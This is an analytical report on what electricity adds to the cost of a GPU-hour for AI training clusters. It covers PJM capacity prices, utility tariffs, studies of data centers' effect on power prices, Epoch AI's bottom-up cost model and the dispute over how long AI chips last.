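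A new site also has to pay upfront for its grid connection, that is, the substation and any lines the utility must build to reach it. At a hypothetical $200 per kW of peak load, spread over the same period as a building with a capital recovery factor of 0.13, the connection costs $26 a year per kW. A site that averages 58 percent of its peak uses 5,081 kWh a year per kW, so the connection adds 0.5 cents per kWh. Real costs depend on the distance to the grid and the grid's condition. A cost model that already counts the connection as a purchase, as Epoch AI does for substations, should not also add it to the electricity price.

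The last item is the *minimum payment*. Before building equipment for one very large customer, a utility wants some assurance that the customer will stay and use it. Avista, a utility in Washington State, requires customers with a demand of at least 3,000 kilovolt-amperes to sign a contract of five years or more with a minimum annual bill. That threshold is roughly 3 megawatts, the peak load of about a thousand GB200 GPUs, so the requirement would apply even to a small training cluster.

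Minimum payments change the marginal running cost as well as the average price. An owner who has to pay for the power anyway saves much less than 14 cents by switching off a GPU for an hour, and may save nothing while the site's consumption is below the minimum.

### A worked example: the capacity charge in PJM

PJM operates the grid for more than 67 million people in the eastern United States, in an area that includes most of Virginia. It holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year, and customers in its area pay for that availability. The price for the year starting in June 2027 is $333.44 per megawatt per day.

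A customer that draws a constant megawatt uses 24,000 kWh in a day, so the capacity charge per kWh is

$333.44 ÷ 24,000 = 1.39 cents

That comes to 2.4 cents per GPU-hour for a GB200. PJM held the auction for the following year in July 2026. Its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives a slightly lower price of $325.00 per megawatt-day, or 1.35 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Few customers draw constant power. Utilities in the region usually divide the capacity cost according to what each customer draws in the few hours of the year when the whole grid is at its busiest. The cost per kWh therefore depends on the customer's average load compared with its load in those hours:

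| Average load as a share of load at the grid's peak | At $333.44 | At $325.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.39 cents per kWh | 1.35 cents per kWh |
| 80% | 1.74 cents | 1.69 cents |
| 58% | 2.40 cents | 2.33 cents |

The bottom row shows the worst case for the GB200 example, in which a site draws its full 2.93 kW per GPU in the grid's busiest hours but averages only 1.69 kW over the year. At the newer price, capacity would cost that site 4.0 cents per GPU-hour, compared with 2.3 cents if it drew only its average in those hours.

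These numbers are a little too high. PJM discounts each power plant's capacity for the risk that the plant will fail when the grid needs it, and the auction price applies to the discounted megawatts. For 2028/29, PJM requires only 0.9401 discounted megawatts for each megawatt of expected peak load. The price per megawatt of load is therefore about $306 per day, or 1.27 cents per kWh at constant load.

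Capacity used to add little to the cost of electricity. The price for 2024/25 was $28.92 per megawatt-day, or 0.12 cents per kWh, and it rose to $269.92 a year later. Utility Dive quotes an estimate by Peter Cavan of Unison Energy that the monthly capacity charge for a 10-megawatt industrial customer will rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028. At the auction prices, a constant 10 megawatts would cost about $8,800 and $99,000 a month. Cavan's figures are about 70 percent of those, which would fit a customer that draws 7 megawatts when the grid peaks.

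Recent prices would have been higher without the cap that applied to the last three auctions. In July 2026, prices reached the cap throughout PJM. New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* reports that without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 per megawatt-day across the region and as much as $776.69 around Chicago. At constant load, those prices equal 2.3 and 3.2 cents per kWh. At the capped price, PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less capacity than its reliability standard requires.

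Cavan expects little change in the 2029/30 price, while analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect reforms that aim to lower it. A company planning a cluster that will run for five years or more should probably allow for the 1.4 cents rising or falling. In the GB200 example, using the uncapped price instead of the capped one would add 1.6 cents to the cost of a GPU-hour.

### Why a new gigawatt customer pays a different price

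State average prices can rank two states in the wrong order. Each January the consulting firm Brubaker & Associates calculates what a large factory would pay under different utilities' tariffs. Its *January 2026 Survey of Electricity Cost for an Industrial Customer* (2026) covers a customer with a 50-megawatt load and a 90 percent load factor that takes power directly from the transmission network. This customer is much more like a training cluster than the average industrial customer, and 50 megawatts would supply about 17,000 GB200 GPUs at peak draw.

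| Cents per kWh | State industrial average, early 2026 | Tariff for 50 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia (Georgia Power) | 7.61 | 9.12 |
| Virginia (Virginia Electric and Power) | 10.28 | 7.52 |

Power for a GB200 costs 4.5 cents an hour less in Georgia than in Virginia based on state average prices, but 2.7 cents an hour less in Virginia based on tariffs. The tariff figures leave out sales tax and cover only one utility in each state, but they are more relevant to a company choosing between the two states.

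A gigawatt customer is 20 times larger again and often doesn't pay a standard tariff. Some large customers buy at prices tied to the local wholesale market, where power plants sell to utilities and traders. These prices vary a lot by place and by day. In August 2026, daily prices for peak hours ranged from 3.7 to 15.0 cents per kWh in PJM and from 4.7 to 9.1 cents in New England, according to EIA. At the PJM prices, energy alone for a GB200 GPU costs 6 to 26 cents an hour. Wholesale power prices follow the price of natural gas in most of the country, so a site's distance from cheap gas affects its bill even if the site doesn't burn gas itself.

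Long-term contracts protect a customer from these swings. For example, a company might agree to buy a wind farm's output for 15 years at a fixed price. PJM notes that customers who own power plants or have contracts with them are not exposed to its auction prices. A contract's price depends on when the parties signed it and on what the seller's plant costs to build and run. EIA's average includes many contracts signed when power was cheaper, and a new customer can't get those terms.

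Regulators in several states have also changed the rules for very large users. According to Georgia Power, rules that Georgia's Public Service Commission approved in January 2025 require new large users such as data centers to pay the costs of serving them. The utility expects a related agreement to save a typical household using 1,000 kWh a month about $102 a year from 2029, or 0.85 cents per kWh. It attributes the saving to revenue from large users, which suggests that they will pay somewhat more than it costs to serve them. VPAP describes a debate in Virginia over a rate class only for data centers.

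The federal government has asked for something similar nationwide. On March 4, 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Google signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), promising to "build, bring, or buy" all the power their data centers need and to pay its full cost. Under the accompanying proclamation (Federal Register, 2026), they will also pay for all the new lines and other delivery equipment that serve their sites, and will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states. They agreed to pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity (TechInformed). In July, President Trump announced that Republican governors, legislators, utilities and more technology companies had joined the pledge (News From The States, 2026).

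The Pledge is voluntary, so its effect on prices depends on what each company negotiates. But if the signers keep to it, the published averages will be a poor guide to their costs. An average price includes power from old plants that customers paid for long ago. A company that must bring its own supply pays for new plants and lines at today's prices. Power from these could cost more or less than the local average. The cost of generating power on site is a separate calculation and depends heavily on how long the company would otherwise wait for a grid connection.

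The promise to pay for unused power can be expensive for a site that fills up slowly. Suppose a company reserves 100 megawatts at 7 cents per kWh and agrees to pay for at least 80 of them at all times. If late chip deliveries keep the site's average draw at 58 megawatts, each kWh it uses effectively costs 9.7 cents. That would add 4.5 cents to the cost of a GB200 GPU-hour, while moving from Texas to Virginia at the average industrial prices would add 5.7 cents.

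### Cents per GPU-hour by state

Multiplying the average prices by 1.7 kWh gives the electricity cost of one GB200 GPU-hour:

| Cents per GPU-hour | Industrial price | Commercial price | Residential price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 11.7 | 14.9 | 26.9 |
| Washington | 12.3 | 19.9 | 25.4 |
| Georgia | 12.9 | 20.3 | 24.6 |
| United States | 15.2 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Virginia | 17.5 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| California | 33.8 | 45.8 | 59.0 |

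The industrial column is the best starting point for a cluster. Using Brubaker & Associates' tariffs would change its figures to 15.5 cents for Georgia and 12.8 cents for Virginia. The residential column mainly shows how wrong an estimate can be if it uses the household price found in most news stories. Costs for other chips scale with energy use, so electricity for an H100, at 1.04 kWh, costs about three fifths as much in every row.

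The table uses 1.7 kWh per GPU-hour for every location. A site in a hot part of Texas might have an annual PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.14, which would raise its electricity cost from 11.7 to 12.3 cents per GPU-hour and cancel its advantage over Washington.

Each extra cent per kWh adds 1.7 cents to the cost of a GPU-hour. Over a year that is $149 per GPU, or about $15 million for a cluster of 100,000. Virginia's industrial average is 3.4 cents per kWh higher than Texas's, so electricity for the same cluster would cost about $50 million a year more in Virginia. That is a large sum in a power contract, but the chips cost far more. In the earlier rack estimate, owning and running one of these GPUs costs about $1.74 an hour, and moving from Texas to Virginia would raise that by a little over 3 percent. Only California's prices are high enough to make a large difference, adding 22 cents an hour to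 the Texas figure, or about 13 percent of the total.

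## Whether large clusters raise the price of power: simulations and statistical studies

The calculations so far treat the price of power as given. That is reasonable for a few hundred GPUs, but a site of several gigawatts uses enough power to change the price. Its demand raises wholesale prices, but the site also helps pay for power lines and other fixed costs, which can lower retail prices.

### Dearer plants and shared fixed costs

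Grid operators run the cheapest available plants first. In most wholesale markets, every plant that runs then receives the price of the most expensive one needed. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, puts the average running cost of American generating units in 2025 at 3.1 cents per kWh for coal, 4.7 cents for gas and 35.6 cents for oil.

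Suppose a region has 10 gigawatts of plants that cost 3 cents per kWh to run, all running at full capacity, and the next plant costs 5 cents. A new 1-gigawatt cluster raises the price to 5 cents for everyone, and total payments go from $300,000 an hour to $550,000. Only $50,000 of the increase pays for the extra generation. The other $200,000 goes to the owners of the old plants, whose costs haven't changed.

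New demand can also lower the average price by spreading fixed costs over more sales. If the average retail price is 12 cents per kWh and an extra kWh costs only 6 cents to supply, a 10 percent increase in sales lowers the average to about 11.5 cents. New demand lowers the average price if it costs less per kWh to serve than the current average, and raises it if it costs more. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026) note in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University review of the research, that nearly every part of the country now needs new plants and lines to serve new demand, and that these have become more expensive.

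### Simulating the grid without data centers

Kay and colleagues estimated data centers' effect on wholesale power prices by simulating which plants run in each hour. They started with hourly government records for more than 3,000 coal, gas and oil units and calculated each unit's running cost from its fuel use, fuel price, upkeep and pollution permits. For every hour and region, the model meets demand at the lowest cost, and the last unit needed sets the price. They then ran the model again without the data centers' demand and took the difference in price as the data centers' effect.

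Nobody publishes how much power each data center draws, so the study tested several assumptions, from half of a mid-range estimate to every site running at full power all the time. The model also leaves out the cost of starting plants and any bids above cost by their owners. It matches average prices better than hourly ones. Without the most extreme 2 percent of hours, its average price was 3 percent below the real one, but the correlation between modeled and real hourly prices was only 0.50.

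The March 2026 version found that data centers had already raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent on average nationwide. It assumed that power flows between regions would have been the same without data centers. In October, Kay and colleagues published a revision in which 23 regions trade power within the limits of the lines between them. The estimated price increase for 2025 is now 6.9 percent nationally and 15.0 percent in northern Virginia. Trade also spreads the increase to regions with few data centers.

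The projections for 2028 depend mostly on how many of the planned data centers open. In the March version, prices rose by about 50 percent if all of them opened on time and ran constantly, and in many hours there wasn't enough generation to meet demand. With 40 percent of the planned data center capacity removed and more realistic use, prices rose by about 20 percent. In the October version's preferred scenario, they rose by 12.3 percent. The March version also found much larger increases in generating costs if companies build only a quarter or half of the planned solar capacity and no new wind farms.

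Texas had the second-largest amount of data center capacity, but the March version put the effect on its wholesale price at less than 0.1 cents per kWh, probably because developers there built so much new supply. In the region covering Virginia and the Carolinas, the effect was about 0.5 cents. Kay and colleagues also calculated where data centers would have gone if they were sited only to minimize power plants' running costs. Texas would have had about 49 percent of their demand instead of 12 percent, and the Virginia region less than 1 percent instead of 39 percent. The calculation ignores transmission limits, fiber connections and construction costs, but a gap that large suggests companies were not choosing sites mainly for cheap generation.

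### Comparing prices across states

The simulation leaves out the fixed costs in retail prices. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to measure the whole effect of data centers on retail prices from 2015 to 2024. Two of them work at EPRI, the power industry's research institute. They combined official figures on electricity sales and revenue in the 48 contiguous states with a commercial database of data center openings, excluding cryptocurrency sites.

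A simple comparison of states could mislead, because companies may build data centers where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make it look as though data centers had lowered prices. The study therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects where data centers go but has no other connection with power prices. The variable was the length of highway in each state under the 1947 plan for the interstate system. Fiber-optic cables, which data centers need, often follow those highways.

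The researchers first predicted each state's data center capacity from its planned highways, then tested whether states with more predicted capacity had different residential prices. They controlled for population and economic output, since highways affect both. The result is causal only if the old highway plan has no other link with today's power prices, which is hard to verify. For example, states with long highways also tend to be large, and a large state may have unusual network costs.

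The study reported that doubling data center capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 12.1 percent, though the estimated elasticity of −0.035 implies a fall of 2.4 percent. The effects on industrial and commercial prices were much smaller, and Watten and colleagues conclude that the savings went mainly to households. This effect is therefore unlikely to noticeably lower the price that the owner of a training cluster pays.

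The size of the residential result is open to doubt. The instrument predicts data center capacity only weakly over the full period, although the researchers used a test that allows for this. Ordinary regressions gave effects between −0.1 and −1.0 percent, and a comparison of year-to-year changes gave zero. The researchers suggest that the benefit takes time to appear. Because the highway plan never changes, the method can only compare states within the same region. Texas, California, Florida and New York each form a region of their own, so the result provides almost no evidence about them.

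The estimated fall also seems too large for its proposed cause. Watten and colleagues calculate that data centers lowered the average household's rates by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. Data centers used only about 4.5 percent of the country's electricity in 2024. Even if the retail price covered only fixed costs and data centers paid the same share of them per kWh as other customers, they would have lowered the price by only about 4.5 percent. Cheaper new power plants don't seem to explain the rest, because the estimate hardly changed when the researchers controlled for new plants. Using only the data from 2019 onward halves the estimate, which makes it easier to believe.

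### How far the findings conflict

Wholesale prices can rise while retail prices hardly move. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California found this pattern in related data when they compared prices before and after data centers opened. According to NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief that Hiatt co-wrote for an energy think tank, wholesale prices in a zone were 0.34 cents per kWh higher in the year after an opening. But a doubling of a utility's data center capacity was associated with only a 0.62 percent rise in residential prices, less than $1 a month for a typical household. The rise was mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, which may be less able to protect themselves against wholesale prices. The retail result is a correlation, and prices in fast-growing areas may have risen for other reasons.

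A rough calculation shows why the retail effect could be so small. Energy makes up about half of the retail price, according to Kay and colleagues, so a 6.9 percent increase in wholesale prices adds about 3.5 percent to the retail price. If data centers use 4.5 percent of all electricity and pay a proportional share of existing fixed costs, they lower the other half of the price by 4.5 percent, which takes about 2.3 percent off the retail price. Overall, the retail price rises by roughly 1 percent. The increase would be larger if the grid needed expensive new lines, and the retail price could fall if new plants brought wholesale prices back down.

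The studies also allow different amounts of time for the power system to respond. Kay and colleagues' estimates for past years keep the set of power plants fixed, so they capture the effect before new demand leads to new construction. Watten and colleagues' estimates include plants and lines built in response. Where building is easy, the long-run effect should be smaller than the short-run one. But construction is currently slow, and Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result.

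Their data also end in 2024. *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026) reports that retail prices rose 2.5 percent faster than inflation in 2025. Rivera Rivota and colleagues attribute recent increases to several causes, including storm damage, wildfire prevention and the replacement of old equipment, so the 2025 rise alone doesn't show that data centers raised prices. But it makes the earlier period a less reliable guide to the next few years.

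National and state averages can hide large local effects. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite data in which wholesale prices near data centers rose by up to 20 percent more than prices over 150 miles away. States where demand grew faster generally had smaller retail price increases between 2019 and 2024, but E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that this pattern did not hold in PJM.

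A data center can also cover the cost of its own service and still raise other customers' bills. In the study funded by a data center company, Bertolacini and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm E3, modeled a 100-megawatt site on a Virginia utility's new tariff for large users. Over the life of the equipment, the site paid $836 million, which was $37 million more than it cost to serve. Cheaper power sources raised the surplus to $166 million, and more expensive ones turned it into a $92 million shortfall. The calculation doesn't include any increase in the wholesale price that other customers pay, so it can't show whether data centers raise household bills overall.

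### What the increase adds to a GPU-hour

A wholesale increase of $10 per megawatt-hour is 1 cent per kWh, or 1.7 cents per GB200 GPU-hour. The table applies this conversion to the main estimates. Where a study gives only a percentage, the table uses a wholesale price of 4 cents per kWh, which is close to the average in American markets from 2021 to 2025. The last column assumes a household that uses 1,152 kWh a month and eventually pays the full wholesale increase.

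| Estimate | Source | Cents per kWh | Cents per GPU-hour | Household, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | Kay and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.5 | $3 |
| Northern Virginia, 2025 | Kay and colleagues | 0.60 | 1.0 | $7 |
| Year after a data center opens | NCEA | 0.34 | 0.6 | $4 |
| United States, 2028, preferred scenario | Kay and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.8 | $6 |
| United States, 2028, everything built and running constantly | Kay and colleagues | 4.0 | 6.8 | $46 |

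The most extreme of these would raise the $1.74 total cost of a GPU-hour by about 4 percent, and the others by well under 1 percent. A cluster's owner therefore has little reason to avoid a region because of data centers' effect on wholesale prices, though the region's other customers may have strong reason to object.

In a simulation of Texas, the increase in power prices depended heavily on where developers could build new gas plants. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled 371 announced data-center projects in the state with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. If developers could add gas plants only at existing plant sites, the wholesale price from May to October would be 1.12 cents per kWh higher for a customer with constant demand, which would add 1.9 cents to a GB200 GPU-hour. If they could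 also build beside the data centers, the increase would be 0.46 cents per kWh, or 0.8 cents per GPU-hour.

Households would also pay for new transmission, bringing their total increase to 1.64 cents per kWh in the first case and 0.92 cents in the second, or about $19 and $11 a month at average use. The 1.64-cent increase would rise to 1.87 cents if the data centers paid none of the transmission costs. All these results assume that supply grows with demand. *AI for AI* (2026) finds that without new supply, data center growth would roughly double the average wholesale price in Texas within a decade. It also argues that private investors might build too little because each new plant lowers the price their existing plants receive.

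When a cluster raises the wholesale price of power, other customers pay most of the added cost. In Zhou and colleagues' model, adding 5 gigawatts of data centers at any of six Texas locations raised the average wholesale price by 0.41 to 0.46 cents per kWh, as long as the grid could expand. The increase costs the new data centers 0.7 to 0.8 cents per GPU-hour. If all other customers together use 50 gigawatts, the increase costs them ten times as much in total as it costs the data centers.

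Customers with fixed-price contracts avoid the increase until those contracts end. Roughly half of the extra money goes to the owners of plants that would have run anyway, according to Kay and colleagues' October revision. In states where a utility owns the plants and regulators set its prices based on its costs, that half should eventually return to customers through lower rates.

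## Electricity's share of the total: bottom-up cost models

Even the largest price increase in those studies would add less than 7 cents to a GPU-hour. Whether that matters to a cluster's owner depends on the rest of the cost. One of the most detailed public estimates is Epoch AI's 2026 model of a data center with 1 gigawatt of IT equipment. Epoch AI built the model from the bottom up, pricing each thing the owner has to buy and adding up the results. The total is $8.5 billion a year, of which electricity is about $590 million, or 7 percent.

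### The power bill of a 1-gigawatt site

The model describes a typical site that a large American cloud company owns and runs, with GB200 NVL72 racks throughout and all its power from the grid. It isn't an estimate for any real facility. The power bill comes from the usual formula, applied to the whole site for a year:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh = $591 million

Epoch AI's price of 8.34 cents is an average of the states' industrial prices for 2024, weighted by the number of data center projects in each state, regardless of their size. Prices have risen since. At the national industrial average for August 2026, 9.64 cents, the bill would be $683 million and electricity's share 8 percent. The share would be just under 6 percent at Texas's early-2026 average of 6.90 cents and 15 percent at California's 19.86 cents. At the original price but a load factor of 60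 percent, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's assumptions imply, the bill would be $500 million.

A megawatt of computing equipment uses roughly the same electricity whichever chips it contains, so electricity's share of the total depends heavily on the equipment's cost per megawatt. Amelia Michael's 100-megawatt model, which supports the comparison in GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, came to $10.8 million per megawatt a year. Epoch AI started from that model, replaced its H100 servers with GB200 racks, made the site ten times larger and updated some prices, and the total fell to $8.5 million. Epoch AI's power bill per megawatt would have been only 5.5 percent of the older total.

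### Putting purchases on a yearly basis

Epoch AI multiplies purchase prices by the capital recovery factors given earlier to get yearly costs that can be compared with the power bill. The factor for servers and network equipment, 0.24, assumes a five-year life and a 6.4 percent cost of capital.

Suppose an owner spends $100 on servers. At a factor of 0.24, the servers have to bring in $24 a year. In the first year, $6.40 of that is the return on the money and $17.60 repays part of the purchase. That leaves $82.40 to recover, so in the second year the return falls to $5.27 and the repayment rises to $18.73. After five years the owner has recovered the $100 and earned a total return of $20.

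At the same cost of capital, the building's factor of 0.13 implies a life of about 11 years. That is short for a building, though some of the cooling and electrical equipment inside may need replacing by then. A 20-year life would lower the factor to 0.09 and reduce the building's yearly cost by almost a third.

### From $8.5 billion a year to $2.03 an hour

One GB200 GPU and its share of the other IT equipment draw up to 2.09 kW, so 1 gigawatt is enough for about 478,000 GPUs. Over the 8,760 hours in a year they provide 4.19 billion GPU-hours, which gives

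total cost: $8.5 billion ÷ 4.19 billion = $2.03 per GPU-hour

electricity: $591 million ÷ 4.19 billion = $0.14 per GPU-hour

Epoch AI bases its server and network costs on public estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis's Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, put an NVL72 rack at $3.1 million for a large cloud company, or $3.9 million with networking, storage and other items. The 478,000 GPUs fill about 6,640 racks, so at those prices the equipment costs $26 billion. The rack estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* supplies a figure for the building, at $1.39 million per rack without the land. Together these prices give an approximate breakdown of the $2.03:

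| Part | Purchase price | Yearly cost | Per GPU-hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $20.6 billion | $4.9 billion | $1.18 | 58% |
| Network | $5.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.30 | 15% |
| Building, electrical plant, cooling | $9.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.29 | 14% |
| Electricity | | $0.6 billion | $0.14 | 7% |
| Land, staff, upkeep, taxes and the rest | | $0.5 billion | $0.12 | 6% |
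| **Total** | | **$8.5 billion** | **$2.03** | **100%** |

Only the total and the electricity row are based entirely on Epoch AI's own numbers, and the last row is the remainder. The breakdown can't exactly match Epoch AI's, because these purchase prices imply a total of $12 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years, while Epoch AI gets about $13 billion. Epoch AI therefore probably attributes a few billion dollars more to equipment than the table does, and less to the building and the rest.

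The number of GPUs could explain this. If the model includes only 132 kW per rack and leaves out the switches and management servers outside the racks, 1 gigawatt is enough for about 545,000 GPUs. The cost would then be $1.78 per GPU-hour, including 12 cents for electricity. Electricity's share would still be 7 percent, because the total cost and the power bill are both divided by the same number of GPUs.

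### What the network costs

Epoch AI estimates the network's cost by subtracting the cost of the servers from the cost of the whole cluster, rather than pricing switches and cables individually. With Patel and Nishball's prices, the remainder is $0.8 million per rack, or 21 percent of the $3.9 million total. For H100 servers, which cost about $190,000 alone and $250,000 with everything included, it is 24 percent. Both remainders include storage and other items, so they overstate the network's cost.

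Other estimates of the network's share are mostly lower. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* assumed that network equipment makes up 19 percent of the cluster's cost, based on NVIDIA's reference design for H100 clusters. The share in that design rises to 20 percent at 4,096 GPUs, because larger clusters need a third layer of switches. Another hardware expert estimated 10 to 20 percent for the study, for clusters of the older A100. The largest training clusters have many times more GPUs than these designs and probably need more network equipment per GPU.

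The broker Bernstein's breakdown covers the whole data center, including the building. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, switches make up about 3 percent of the budget, and network cards, copper cables, and processors that handle network traffic add 2 to 3 percent each, for a total of 9 to 12 percent. On the same basis, the $0.8 million per rack would be 15 percent.

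Analysts disagree about the network's share partly because they classify components differently. A network card sits inside a server, so one analyst may count it as network and another as part of the server, with no effect on the total. But the network's price is also uncertain. The network adds 15 cents to a GPU-hour if it makes up 10 percent of the cluster's cost and 30 cents if it makes up 20 percent, a difference about as large as the whole electricity cost of a GPU-hour.

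### Equipment life matters more than the price of power

Epoch AI reran its model with shorter and longer lives for the computing equipment:

| Life of IT equipment | Capital recovery factor | Total per year | Per GPU-hour | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.38 | $13 billion | $3.10 | 4.5% |
| 5 years | 0.24 | $8.5 billion | $2.03 | 7.0% |
| 7 years | 0.18 | $7 billion | $1.67 | 8.4% |

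Electricity costs 14 cents per GPU-hour in every row.

Extending the equipment's life from five years to six lowers the factor from 0.24 to 0.21. On $26 billion of equipment, that saves about $880 million a year, more than the entire power bill. Shortening it to four years would add about $1.3 billion a year. The cost of capital has a similar effect. A smaller company that has to earn 10 percent instead of 6.4 percent would need an extra $620 million a year from the computing equipment alone, which is also more than the power bill.

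Some other costs that vary by location are just as large. Epoch AI sets sales tax at zero because most states exempt data center equipment. A state that charged 6 percent on $26 billion of equipment would add about $370 million a year to the owner's costs, the same as a 63 percent increase in the price of power. A company comparing two states could easily lose more from a missing tax exemption than it saved on cheaper power.

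Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, argues that operators who are prepared to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. The cost estimate supports this, since doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of a GPU-hour from $2.03 to $2.17. Getting enough power is a separate problem, which a model of yearly costs doesn't cover.

### The dispute over how long AI chips last

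Investors have argued about the useful life of AI chips since late 2025. The investor Michael Burry accuses the large technology companies of assuming lives that are too long, which lowers each year's depreciation and raises reported profit. He estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Alphabet now depreciate some types of server over four to six years, while NVIDIA releases new products every 12 to 18 months.

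The dispute bears directly on electricity's share because Epoch AI bases its five-year life partly on the companies' own depreciation disclosures, which Burry objects to.

There is good evidence that the chips don't wear out quickly. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that large cloud companies retired three older NVIDIA chips, the K80, V100 and P100, after about seven to nine years, none of them because the chips had stopped working. The Delta research cluster had to replace only 0.36 percent of its A100s and 0.82 percent of its H100s per year. Some commentators cite a failure rate of 9 percent a year, derived from Meta's log of a 54-day training run. But Meta counted interrupted jobs, including those interrupted by memory errors, most of which clear after a restart.

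This evidence is weaker for recent hardware. Delta's H100 figure covers 608 cards over 146 days, so it amounts to about two replacements. The GB200 is even newer, and Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that the copper connections between the GPUs in its racks were still unreliable, even after extensive testing before use. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* mentions concern that extreme heat could make AI chips fail sooner. Neither these reports nor the V100's long service establishes whether a GB200 will last three years or eight.

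A chip can also become obsolete while it still works, which is Burry's main concern. If a new chip does the same calculations for much less money, customers will pay less for the old one. So far the rental market hasn't followed that pattern. Duprey reports that Carmen Li, who runs the price-tracking company Silicon Data, said rents for certain older GPUs were rising. In August 2026 NVIDIA's finance chief described the company's computing hardware as "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". NVIDIA has an interest in saying so, but the rising rents are consistent with its claim.

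However, high rents during a shortage are weak evidence of what rents will be afterward. NVIDIA expects supply to remain a constraint at least through the end of its 2028 fiscal year. Duprey warns that NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and reduce demand for older ones. A GB200 that a company installs in 2026 and writes off over five years has to earn money until 2031.

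Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) responds to this kind of argument that even if old chips still work, that doesn't prove the accounting is right or the investment earned enough. A chip may run for eight years and still earn most of its money in the first three. Zeoli, on the opposite side of the debate, accepts a six-year life but also argues that GPUs earn their money much earlier than companies assume in their depreciation schedules.

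*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* gives two reasons to worry less about short chip lifetimes. It calculates that a fully used rack earns back its cost in about a year at list rents, and it notes that older chips can move to less demanding work. Both points have some merit, although customers on long contracts pay less than list rents. Reuse matters for training costs because a company that trains on a GPU for three years and then uses it to answer users' queries for three more shouldn't charge the whole purchase price to training.

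If chips do lose value early, electricity's share changes as they age. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* has a formula for this, based on how fast the performance of new chips improves for the same money. Hardware keeps about 72 percent of its value after each year, and the cost of using it at any moment is the rate at which it is losing value:

hardware cost per hour = current value × 0.32 ÷ 8,760

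At SemiAnalysis's prices, one GB200 GPU with its share of the server and network costs about $54,000 when new. The table applies the formula to that price and adds 14 cents for electricity and 41 cents for the building and everything else:

| Age of the hardware | Hardware cost per hour | Total per GPU-hour | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $1.99 | $2.54 | 6% |
| 3 years | $0.76 | $1.30 | 11% |
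| 5 years | $0.40 | $0.94 | 15% |

The formula leaves out the return on capital, and rising rents for old GPUs suggest that it currently overstates how much value they lose. But it shows why cheap power matters more to the owner of an old cluster. The chips have less value left to lose, so electricity makes up more of the remaining cost.

### Why other models give different shares

Published estimates for other clusters put electricity at 6 to 10 percent of the cost of a GPU-hour:

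| Estimate | Chip | Total per GPU-hour | Electricity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 1-gigawatt site | GB200 | $2.03 | 14 cents | 7% |
| *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* | GB200 | $1.74 | 17 cents | 10% |
| Patel and Nishball | H100 | $1.42 | 9 cents | 6% |
| Epoch AI, training of Grok 4 | H100 | $1.99 | 16 cents | 8% |
| *Beyond Benchmarks* | A800 | $0.78 | 8 cents | 10% |

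Electricity's share is just under 10 percent when the purchases in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* are converted to a yearly cost, as calculated earlier for the chips' owner. Dividing the $105,000 yearly electricity bill by the full $4.5 million of purchases gives only 2.3 percent, because it compares one year of electricity with equipment that lasts for many years.

Two assumptions explain the gap between that and Epoch AI's 7 percent. The rack accounts include no separate purchase of the network that connects the racks. Adding SemiAnalysis's figure of $0.8 million, or $192,000 a year, lowers the share to 8 percent. The accounts also assume a higher power bill. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a rack's electricity costs $89,000 a year, which lowers the share further to 7 percent and brings the total to $2.03 per GPU-hour. The exact match is luck, but it suggests that the two estimates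 differ little in other respects.

The $1.42 for an H100 is the hourly cost Patel and Nishball assume before any rental profit. The table's 9 cents for electricity is the 1.04 kWh from the H100 measurements multiplied by 8.34 cents per kWh. Patel and Nishball find that a GB200 GPU costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, which would be $2.27 an hour. That is 24 cents more than the figure from Epoch AI's model, and assuming a four-year equipment life would make a larger difference. A GB200 also uses about 1.6 times as much electricity per hour, so electricity's share of the cost is about 6 percent for either chip.

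The Chinese estimate in *Beyond Benchmarks* is for an A800, a version of the A100 that NVIDIA made for China. It counts three things:

- depreciation of 64 cents an hour, from a price of 120,000 yuan (about $17,000) over three years
- electricity of 8 cents, from a draw of 0.4 kW, a PUE of 1.5 and a price of 1 yuan (14 cents) per kWh
- maintenance of 6 cents, at 3 percent of the purchase price a year

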